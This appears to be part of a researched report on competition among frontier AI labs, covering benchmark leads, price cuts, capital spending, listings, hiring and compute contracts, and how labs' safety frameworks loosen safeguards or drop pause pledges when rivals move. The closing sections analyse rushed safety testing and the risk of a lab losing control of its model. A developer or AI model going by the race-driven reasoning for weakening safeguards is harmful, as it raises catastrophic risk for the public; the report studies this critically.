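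The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times", but Epoch AI's count includes changes between models from the same company. For example, OpenAI's o1 took the lead from its o1-mini in December 2024. By the scores in Epoch AI's table, four OpenAI models led in succession from December 2025: GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. The website Globaia, using Epoch AI's scores up to a later date, counts 12 changes between companies since GPT-4.

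Some changes in the lead are also too small to mean much. Epoch AI counts any increase as a new lead, even one within the margin of error. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, both released on 5 February, beat the previous record with scores of 155.9 and 155.6, but the uncertainty on each score is several points wide. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 overtook GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160, according to ProPakistani, but after Epoch AI recalculated its scores, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead again by 0.3 points.

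The lead can change often without faster progress. A lab that improves its models by 12 points a year can release one 12-point update or six 2-point updates. The second schedule gives models many more chances to pass one another, although the technology advances at the same rate. The Decoder observes that the jumps between leaders have become smaller as well as quicker, which is what shorter release cycles would produce. Competition may well be shortening the cycles, since a company that waits a year loses customers to one that updates every two months. It would then affect how often labs release improvements more than how much they improve their models.

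Having the top model has also become less valuable. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist DeLong cites an estimate that the top model's advantage over the rest has shrunk from 26 to 6 percent, and concludes that models are becoming a commodity that buyers choose mainly by price.

### The price war

The strongest evidence of a reaction in the autumn of 2026 concerns prices. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, it cut the price of its flagship from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens. Eight days later OpenAI cut its own flagship's prices by the same amounts, from the same starting prices. OpenAI's launch announcement also compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Fable 5.2, so the company had tested Fable 5.2 within about a week of its release. OpenAI might have chosen a round 20 percent cut independently, but eight days is enough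 time to change a price in response to a rival, though not to develop a new model.

Two models with the same price per token can cost very different amounts to use. OpenAI claimed that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional tasks at 5 percent of the cost. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese newsletter, notes that the difference may come from the number of tokens each model used or from test conditions that OpenAI selected.

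The price of processing text with AI fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, according to Morningstar data cited by Yeni Şafak. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Nolan that OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price war that was "driving down their ability to profit". Customers and open models add to the pressure. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported in June that customers had begun to question their bills, after one company accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text in August, up from 13 percent in April, although nearly two thirds of the spending still went to Anthropic.

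What a price cut does to the money for the next model depends on whether costs fall with it. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent 55 percent of its revenue on computing, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Out of every $100, that leaves $45 for staff, sales and everything else. If Anthropic cuts prices by 20 percent and customers use Claude as before, revenue falls to $80 and the remainder to $25. Supposing that computing costs rise in step with use, customers would have to use 80 percent more to restore the $45. If each token also becomes 20 percent cheaper to produce, 25 percent more use is enough. (Some of Anthropic's computing goes into training, which doesn't grow with use, so the true requirements are lower.)

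Anthropic and OpenAI both said in September that they were passing on savings from greater efficiency, which would be the milder explanation for their price cuts. So far demand has grown fast enough to make up for the cuts. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, and its operating loss for the first half of the year had shrunk to $693 million from $2.14 billion. A Morningstar analyst quoted by Yeni Şafak expected total spending on AI to hold up even after a 90 percent price cut, as long as use kept growing at its current pace. That condition is hard to meet, since Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 145 percent to 45 percent over the summer.

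If growth slows further, low prices will hurt some labs sooner than others. Meta, which has advertising income, offered a model called Muse Ember for 10 cents per million input tokens, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon at $2, a quarter of the price of Fable 5.2, though it planned to double that on 1 December. Google can afford to win customers with introductory prices for longer than a company that sells only AI.

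Thin margins should slow a lab down by leaving less money for training, but they also make a new model more urgent, because a lab with a clearly better product can charge more until the others catch up. Anthropic has described a similar urgency to investors. In thezvi's reading of its prospectus, the company's central plan is to use AI to speed up its own research, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. Anthropic had enough cash to pay for its next models regardless of prices that autumn, so for now the urgency probably outweighs the shortage of money.

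## The race for capital, computing power and staff

A lab that wants to train a larger model needs money, computing power and people who know how to use them. Companies bid against one another for all three, often a year or more before the resulting model reaches customers.

### What the largest companies spend

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure in 2025. After reporting their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, according to the Financial Times. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives each company's forecast for 2026 at three dates.

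| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion |

In the third quarter the four companies spent more than $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell to $62 billion over twelve months from $209 billion in the previous twelve. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more in the quarter than their businesses brought in. Alphabet had also promised its suppliers $924 billion in future purchases. Amazon and Alphabet expect to spend considerably more in 2027, and Bank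 of America estimates that the biggest data-centre builders could spend $1.16 trillion that year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

All four companies raised their forecasts between January and July. This could be because they were watching each other, because they were serving the same growing market, or both. The order of their announcements doesn't show which, because they report results within days of one another. Microsoft cut its forecast in October because its suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

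### Fear of falling behind and unmet demand

Sundar Pichai defended this spending on an earnings call in July 2024, saying that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He added that Alphabet could find other uses for any data centres it turned out not to need. In a podcast interview in September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that the greater risk was building too slowly for superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. He said Meta would be "out of position" if superintelligence arrived in three years and the company had planned for five.

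Neither man named a competitor, but a company loses more by building too late if its customers can go elsewhere. Suppose a company is deciding whether to build a data centre. If it builds and demand disappoints, it loses $4 billion. If it doesn't build and demand arrives, it loses $2 billion in profit when customers are willing to wait, and $8 billion when they leave for a competitor for good. The company should therefore build only if it thinks strong demand is more than two-thirds likely when it has no competitor, but more than one-third likely when it has one. A company that puts the chance at one half would build because of competition, though its chief executive could truthfully tell investors that it was building to meet demand.

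In 2026 executives talked mostly about demand. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October that AI was a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and that spreading the cost over 25 years would have been more convenient. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence in Amazon's or Google's remarks that quarter. Sales figures support Jassy's account. Revenue grew 39 percent at Amazon's cloud business and 103 percent at Google's, and Google said customers wanted more capacity than it could supply, according to Business Standard. Microsoft's Azure grew 48 percent.

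Meta fits this explanation less well, because it has no cloud business on the scale of the other three. It told investors that its AI app, Muse, needs a great deal of computing power, and that it expects to make the app more than ten times cheaper to run within a year. So Meta is building for revenue it hopes to have later, and Zuckerberg's fear of being late explains its spending better than demand from current customers does.

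Alphabet has both motives. *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Google put more AI into its search engine as ChatGPT grew, and that it now earns less from advertising when people use AI Mode. Growth in revenue from search and related services slowed from 19 percent in the first quarter to 12 percent in the third. Alphabet's shares then lost almost $500 billion in a day, yet the company kept its spending plan. Google had held LaMDA back partly to avoid losing advertising revenue, so the fact that it now accepts that loss is good evidence that competition changed its choice.

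### Two companies on the way to the stock market

OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fund their research, so they also compete for investors. OpenAI completed a $122 billion round in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to finanzen.ch's *Anthropic-Aktie als Massstab* (2026). Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion in June by listing its shares.

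OpenAI and Anthropic each wanted to be the first to list. In May many advisers expected OpenAI to file first, and OpenAI had told some investors that it might list as early as September. Anthropic filed a confidential draft prospectus on 1 June, and OpenAI filed a week later. Executives at both companies had pressed their bankers for information about the other's plans, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, and some banks that worked for both set up barriers between their teams. OpenAI could not have prepared a prospectus in a week, so Anthropic's filing could have affected only the date on which OpenAI filed.

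The first company to go public could shape how investors judged the second. Anthropic counts everything its customers pay as revenue, including the part it passes on to Amazon and Google, while OpenAI counts only what is left after paying Microsoft. OpenAI's chief revenue officer told staff in April that the company considered Anthropic's figures inflated, partly to reassure employees who were demoralised by Anthropic's growth. Gil Luria, an analyst at D. A. Davidson, said that listing first would let Anthropic establish how frontier labs report their finances.

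Altman wanted to take OpenAI public so quickly that he clashed with Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, who doubted the company could meet the obligations of a public listing in time. Three people familiar with the matter said he told her to figure it out or hire bankers and lawyers who could. After Anthropic's filing, Altman said on television that he did not want to rush.

Rivalry had sped up OpenAI's paperwork for a listing, but the company soon gave up on listing first because it hoped for a higher price. By 29 June it was considering a delay to 2027 because Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). In August Friar told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In September Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go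 public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at an offer price of $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The offering raised $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion. Seven companies, most of them its suppliers, bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately, according to Anthropic (2026). The shares fell below the offer price at one point, but by 3 December they were 45 percent above it (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, 2026).

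OpenAI meanwhile struggled to raise money. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that two people told Reuters in October that OpenAI was hurrying to secure investors' commitments before Anthropic listed. In September it had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December it was seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had given investors more time to decide. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports a latest quarterly operating loss of about $13.5 billion for OpenAI and $567 million for Anthropic. OpenAI now plans to list in the first half of 2027.

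In Richardson's equations, a rival's spending can only push a country's own spending up, but a lab that raises a great deal of money may leave less for its competitor. One investor in both labs called OpenAI the biggest loser from Anthropic's listing. Some of OpenAI's difficulty had other causes. Its annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 percent below its own forecast for the quarter, and technology shares had fallen since early October. The same market hurt Anthropic, which prospective buyers had valued at up to $2 trillion in early October and at $1.2–1.3 trillion a month later.

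The setback may not slow OpenAI's research in the near term. The company said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. It reportedly expects to use up $40 billion of cash in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). At that rate, the $130 billion would last about three years.

### Meta's offers and OpenAI's response

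The contest for staff was most intense in the summer of 2025. Meta's Llama 4 models had disappointed many developers that April. In June the company invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence group. Zuckerberg personally contacted researchers at other labs. Altman said on his brother's podcast that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff $100 million signing bonuses, and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few people in senior roles could expect such terms.

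Several OpenAI researchers did leave over the following weeks, including Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT and became chief scientist of Meta's new group. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote to staff at the end of June that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". He said OpenAI was recalibrating pay. In August, The Verge reported that the company was giving special bonuses to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, worth millions of dollars for some.

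OpenAI's response on pay is one of the clearest reactions by one of these companies to another. Chen's memo shows that managers knew about Meta's offers, named them as the problem and changed pay within weeks. A shortage of researchers would have raised salaries anyway, but it had existed for years, so it does not explain why OpenAI acted that summer. Anthropic faced the same offers, but Amodei said it would not break its system of pay levels to match them, because that would be unfair to colleagues who had received no offer.

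A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Meta does not add to the number of people working on AI, but her knowledge may help Meta catch up. Bidding for researchers directly made research more expensive. Meta then paused hiring in its AI division in August 2025 and cut about 600 AI jobs in October.

Labs can also react by reassigning existing staff. Around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success with them, according to three people who spoke to Reuters. The decision changed what Anthropic built as well as what it paid. As with R1, however, Anthropic may have been responding more to proof that the method worked than to OpenAI as a rival.

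Stock-market listings also affect hiring, because a listed company can pay people in shares that they can sell. OpenAI cannot do this until it lists. Anthropic's listing was expected to make thousands of its current and former employees millionaires.

### Why orders for computing power are hard to undo

Companies order computing power long before they use it. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Much of the capacity it used in early 2026 was therefore based on guesses made in late 2024 and early 2025. Amodei said in December 2025 that his forecasts formed a "cone of uncertainty" so wide that mistakes were hard to avoid. Anthropic was short of computing power at the time, and it later signed dozens of contracts with cloud companies, chipmakers and former cryptocurrency miners, according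 to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*. Customers wanted more of Claude than Anthropic could supply, which was reason enough for it to buy more capacity.

By November 2026 Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations running to 2045, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is more than twice an earlier count of $417 billion, partly because the company kept signing contracts. About half is due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi. A full year of revenue at that rate, about $67 billion, would not quite cover the $70.7 billion.

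Tom's Hardware lists the terms on which Anthropic could leave each of its largest contracts.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave if the supplier performs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161.2 billion in rent | five years from delivery | No |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | at least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | No |
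| Amazon | at least $110 billion | April 2036 | No |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | No |

Except under the SpaceX deal, a lab that slowed down would owe nearly as much as one that did not. These terms do not oblige Anthropic to train larger models, so it could give more of its computing power to customers instead. But it needs revenue to meet its payments. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," Anthropic wrote in its prospectus, as quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Its customers have not made comparable commitments. Most can reduce their use or leave at short notice, and in June 2026 they had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases.

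Other companies have borrowed against these promises. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). The data centres' owners use Anthropic's promise to pay when they raise money for construction. OpenAI has about $750 billion of computing commitments due by the end of the decade, and Oracle and Nvidia count on it as a major customer. If either lab cut back sharply, its landlords and suppliers would also lose money, so they would have good reason to resist.

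When computing power is scarce, a lab achieves less by holding back alone. Suppose suppliers can deliver 100 units next year and three labs want 50 each. If one lab cuts its order to 20, the other two still want 100, so the suppliers sell everything they have and the cautious lab falls behind its rivals. Its restraint lowers the total sold only if the labs together order fewer than 100 units, or if suppliers respond to weaker orders by building less for later years.

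The same scarcity limits how fast labs can race. When every chip is sold, a lab that bids more can raise the price or take chips from another buyer, but it cannot add to that year's supply. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said in September that computing power was the bottleneck for all the company's progress, and that the industry was short of electricity and labour. A lab that wants to respond to a rival's order may therefore have to wait a year or more, and the rival's plans may have changed by then.

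### Demand, finance and suppliers' money

Besides reaction to competitors, the strongest explanation for this buying is customer demand, but it explains some purchases much better than others. At Anthropic, serving customers took at most 27 percent of the $8.95 billion spent on computing in the first half of 2026. At least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Each dollar of computing that served customers brought in almost seven dollars of revenue on average. Anthropic also says that customers consistently wanted more than it could supply, so it could presumably have earned more in the short term by moving chips from research to customers. That it didn't suggests it valued better models more than immediate sales. It may have done so out of ambition, or because it expected customers to leave if a competitor's model was better.

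Demand at the cloud companies also depends partly on the race, because the labs are among their customers. Spread evenly over its term, Anthropic's minimum payment to Google is about $16 billion a year, or 13 percent of Google's cloud revenue at its third-quarter pace. On the same basis, its minimum payment to Amazon is about 6 percent of Amazon's cloud revenue. OpenAI's orders add to the labs' share of the market. But most cloud revenue appears to come from other customers, so competition between labs can account for only part of the unmet demand that Jassy and Google describe.

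Money was easy to raise until the summer of 2026, which may have been a common cause of the companies' expansion. Five large technology companies sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year, and investors put $187 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic between March and May. Raising money became harder in the autumn. Three of the four big spenders lost market value after reporting their October results, and Anthropic's bonds were rated just below investment grade. If easy money had been the main cause of the spending, the companies should then have cut their plans. Instead, the four kept their totals for 2026 nearly unchanged, and Alphabet and Meta planned to raise $85 billion and $95 billion by selling shares. This is limited evidence, however, because only a few weeks had passed and most of the money for 2026 was already committed.

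Suppliers' money is harder to separate from rivalry. In 2023 Amazon and Google agreed to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic, which spent much of it on their cloud services. Such arrangements have since grown much larger. Broadcom could provide Anthropic with $42 billion of financing, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), a summary of a Fortune article. The buyers of the $26.0 billion of shares sold privately in November included Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Micron and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC.

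A supplier that lends to its own customer weakens Richardson's fatigue term. The supplier wants to sell chips, and would want to even if only one lab were buying them. But chip suppliers also compete with each other. Google and Amazon design processors that rival Nvidia's, and financing a large customer is one way to get their designs into use. Anthropic's purchases may therefore be partly due to a race among its suppliers, in addition to its own race with OpenAI.

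Anthropic is also trying to depend less on suppliers that sell competing models. Under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, other companies will provide the land, electricity and buildings while Anthropic leases the computing equipment, with $125.2 billion of rent over five years. The plan responds to rivals' role as suppliers more than to anything they have released. It would make sense even if Google and Amazon stopped improving their models, because either could still favour its own products when chips are short.

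## Safety rules that change when a rival moves

Some AI companies have published in advance part of how their safety policies would respond to rivals. For launches, prices and chip orders, outsiders have to infer a company's response from what it did. The largest labs have written rules about which dangerous abilities they will test their models for and what protections they need before going further. Several have added conditions about competitors, so a rival's conduct can change what a company requires of itself.

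### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI adopted the second version of its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, on 15 April 2025. It tracks three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified them.

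A section on "marginal risk" contains the exception. OpenAI reasoned that another developer might release a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, which would raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires for that ability, on three conditions:

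- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI explained the last condition as a way "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

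OpenAI's rule is a reaction function with a lower limit. Suppose safeguards were scored from 0 to 10 and OpenAI normally required 8. If a rival released an equally dangerous model with safeguards at 3, OpenAI could move to any level above 3 that did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. If the rival then dropped to 1, OpenAI's lower limit would also drop to 1. A promise to keep stronger safeguards than a careless rival is weaker than a promise to stay at 8.

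Labs disclose little about their protections, so the need for confirmation should make the exception hard to use. When Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed common safety standards in late 2026, they said OpenAI was making safety decisions without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

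However, OpenAI also considers rivals' conduct in its ordinary decisions, with fewer conditions. Its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient, partly by weighing the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards because a rival had been careless, without OpenAI invoking the exception. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it need not describe such a judgement as an adjustment.

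Rivals' releases do not change what OpenAI counts as dangerous. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares the help a model gives to novices with the tools available in 2021, not with competitors' newer models.

OpenAI does not appear to have used the exception. In August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework to cover safeguards throughout training and deployment. On 1 September, it classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, which still linked to the 2025 version of the framework. It does not seem to have published a replacement since.

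The law may limit how far OpenAI could use the exception. In May 2026 the company published a separate document, *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European requirements. If a model's remaining risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI does not release it without further protection, and this rule has no exception for competitors' actions. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. The new document is a firmer limit only if OpenAI sets a strict acceptable level, and OpenAI largely decides that level itself.

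### What became of Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced beyond its ability to protect them. Anthropic qualified this pledge in the October 2024 version, reserving the right to consider lowering its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent protections.

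Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. The policy attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to improve its protections while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

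Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The difference is largest for models that could automate much of AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models make a strong case that even attackers backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing them. Its own plan is to fund ambitious security research, log all critical development work and publish reports for outside review. It hopes to lead the industry in reducing risk, but "cannot commit" to following its recommendations on its own.

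Anthropic's policy depends on its competitors in two ways. The company has committed to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. News outlets also reported in February that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A rival that is both careful and close behind could therefore help bind Anthropic to the recommendations while also releasing it from pausing.

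Anthropic's change looks like a reaction, since the company altered a commitment more than two years old and named competition as a cause. One executive told TIME that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reported that the company also cited a lack of effective regulation. But Anthropic was reacting to something it expected, since it acknowledged in the policy that a situation where careful developers pause while careless ones move ahead "has not yet arisen".

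Anthropic had other reasons to change the rule. It said it could not yet specify tests that would show when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, and a rule that stops all training at a threshold is hard to apply without such tests. A promise to pause also becomes a greater burden as a company's models approach the point where it would have to pause. Anthropic would have had this incentive to abandon the pledge even if it had trusted its competitors.

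The company had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In version 3.4 it kept the collective action argument and the commitments related to competitors.

Critics saw the change as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that some outsiders concluded no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. He also asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

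Google DeepMind had a similar condition before Anthropic's change. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that some protections lose much of their value unless developers adopt them broadly, and that its own adoption might depend on what other organisations did. Rivals affect Meta's decisions less directly under its Frontier AI Framework, from the same month. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, which it would not if a competitor had already released an equally capable model. OpenAI avoids this by using a fixed date for comparison.

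### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI had earlier promised the opposite reaction. In its 2018 Charter, it worried that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes the clause as part of the company's current Charter. In Richardson's terms, the reaction coefficient would turn negative, because a rival's success would make OpenAI spend less on its own project.

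The clause has little practical force. OpenAI has never announced that it was applying it, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years, but there is no agreed way to estimate that chance, and OpenAI would decide for itself whether the rival was careful enough. OpenAI responded to Gemini 3 by declaring a code red. This did not break the promise, because few people would have said that Google was about to build AGI, but it shows how far a rival can pull ahead without triggering the clause.

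Using the clause could also conflict with competition law. Felstead lists agreements to restrict output or divide a market among the kinds of cooperation between labs that can draw regulators' attention, and argues that the possibility of a case may deter labs from cooperating. An agreement by one lab to stop competing and help another would raise both concerns.

OpenAI's recent statements suggest that it no longer expects to need the clause. In their 2026 proposal, Altman and Brockman wrote that they wanted an industry "in which many companies can succeed" and compete while following common safety standards, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The Charter's promise, by contrast, assumes that one project will reach AGI first and that the others should help it.

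Both OpenAI rules also give the company a commercial incentive to judge a rival careless about safety. Under the Charter, OpenAI must stop competing with a rival that is careful about safety, and under the Preparedness Framework, it may relax its own requirements when a rival is careless.

### A week to test GPT-4o

A company can follow its written safety rules and still rush the tests they require. OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could converse by voice, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported, citing people familiar with the process, that OpenAI had pressed its safety testers to finish in about a week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the testing team said that the tests had been squeezed but were sufficient, and that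 the company was rethinking its approach. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not cut corners on safety, though the launch had been stressful for its teams.

OpenAI could plan around Google's conference because Google had announced the date well in advance. The Post's account shows that staff were working to a deadline, but it doesn't show that OpenAI chose the deadline because of Google. OpenAI's reply doesn't establish whether more time would have changed the result. The testers may have run every test they planned, but a week leaves little time to investigate a surprising result.

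The problem continued after GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* (2025) mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had struck a good balance. Its new framework relied more on automated tests that could keep up with frequent releases. OpenAI explained this by saying that reasoning methods let it improve models with less new training. Faster releases thus put pressure on testing even when a company isn't responding to a particular rival.

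In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that its culture put growth and rapid model development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company can pursue growth even without rivals, so the allegation alone doesn't show that OpenAI was reacting to competitors.

### Arguments for and against competitor clauses

The main argument for competitor clauses is that a careful company that stops alone gives up the lead to less careful ones. It would lose customers and researchers, and with them its influence over the technology. When computing power is scarce, competitors can also buy the chips it gives up. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. That overstates the difficulty, since OpenAI paused some of its most advanced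 training in September 2026 at what it called a competitive cost.

A second argument concerns misuse. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one model that will provide it. If a rival's model will, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent few attacks and mostly inconvenience legitimate customers.

This argument doesn't work for the risk that a company loses control of its own model. Suppose a rival's model has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster by itself, and ours has a 1 percent chance with strict safeguards and 2 percent with loose ones. If the two risks are independent, the total chance of a disaster is about 3 percent with strict safeguards and 4 percent with loose ones. Our safeguards remove about one percentage point however careless the rival is. OpenAI's exception covers AI research ability as well as weapons, so to exclude such cases it has to rely on its first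 condition, that overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase.

Even the condition that relaxing safeguards must add little risk becomes weaker when several companies apply it. If a careless release has created a 2 percent risk and another lab adds 0.2 percentage points by relaxing its safeguards, that lab can call the increase small. If five labs do the same, the risk rises by half, to about 3 percent, although none of them added much.

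One company's use of its clause can also trigger another's. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards, it would have to say so publicly, which would give every competitor the confirmation that its own exception might require. Anthropic could no longer be confident that other developers were following its recommendations, and Google DeepMind would have a reason to delay its own protections. One release by a company with no such policy could start this sequence. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the careless developer would limit how far it lowered its safeguards, but not all the other companies' conditions include such a limit.

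The same rules could keep all the companies careful, however, as long as each trusts the others to be. When companies know little about each other's safeguards, OpenAI's strict standard stays in place, because OpenAI keeps it until it can confirm that a rival is careless. Anthropic's weaker standard applies in the same situation, because Anthropic follows its stricter recommendations only when it is confident that its rivals are careful. Independent audits could change this by letting companies verify each other's safeguards, although the results would also reveal any failures that might trigger OpenAI's exception.

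Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 specialists over three rounds in late 2025. The panel rated competitive dynamics among the five most severe of 24 AI risks and estimated a 16.6 percent chance that it would cause catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments continued as before. With practical precautions in place, the estimate fell to 10 percent or less. These figures are averages of personal judgements, and there is no separate estimate for companies because the survey's definition of competitive dynamics included races between states.

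### Whether good practice spreads the same way

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that competition can also improve safety, which he calls a "race to the top". In an essay quoted by thezvi, he writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, other companies "become much more interested" in the practice, almost without fail. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

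OpenAI's 2025 framework gives some independent evidence that companies copy safety practices from direct competitors. In footnotes, the company noted that its reports on models' abilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for choosing which risks to track. But writing a report is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, and it is harder to show that a rival's example has led companies to make larger sacrifices. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promised to set an example but declined to follow the policy's most demanding recommendations alone.

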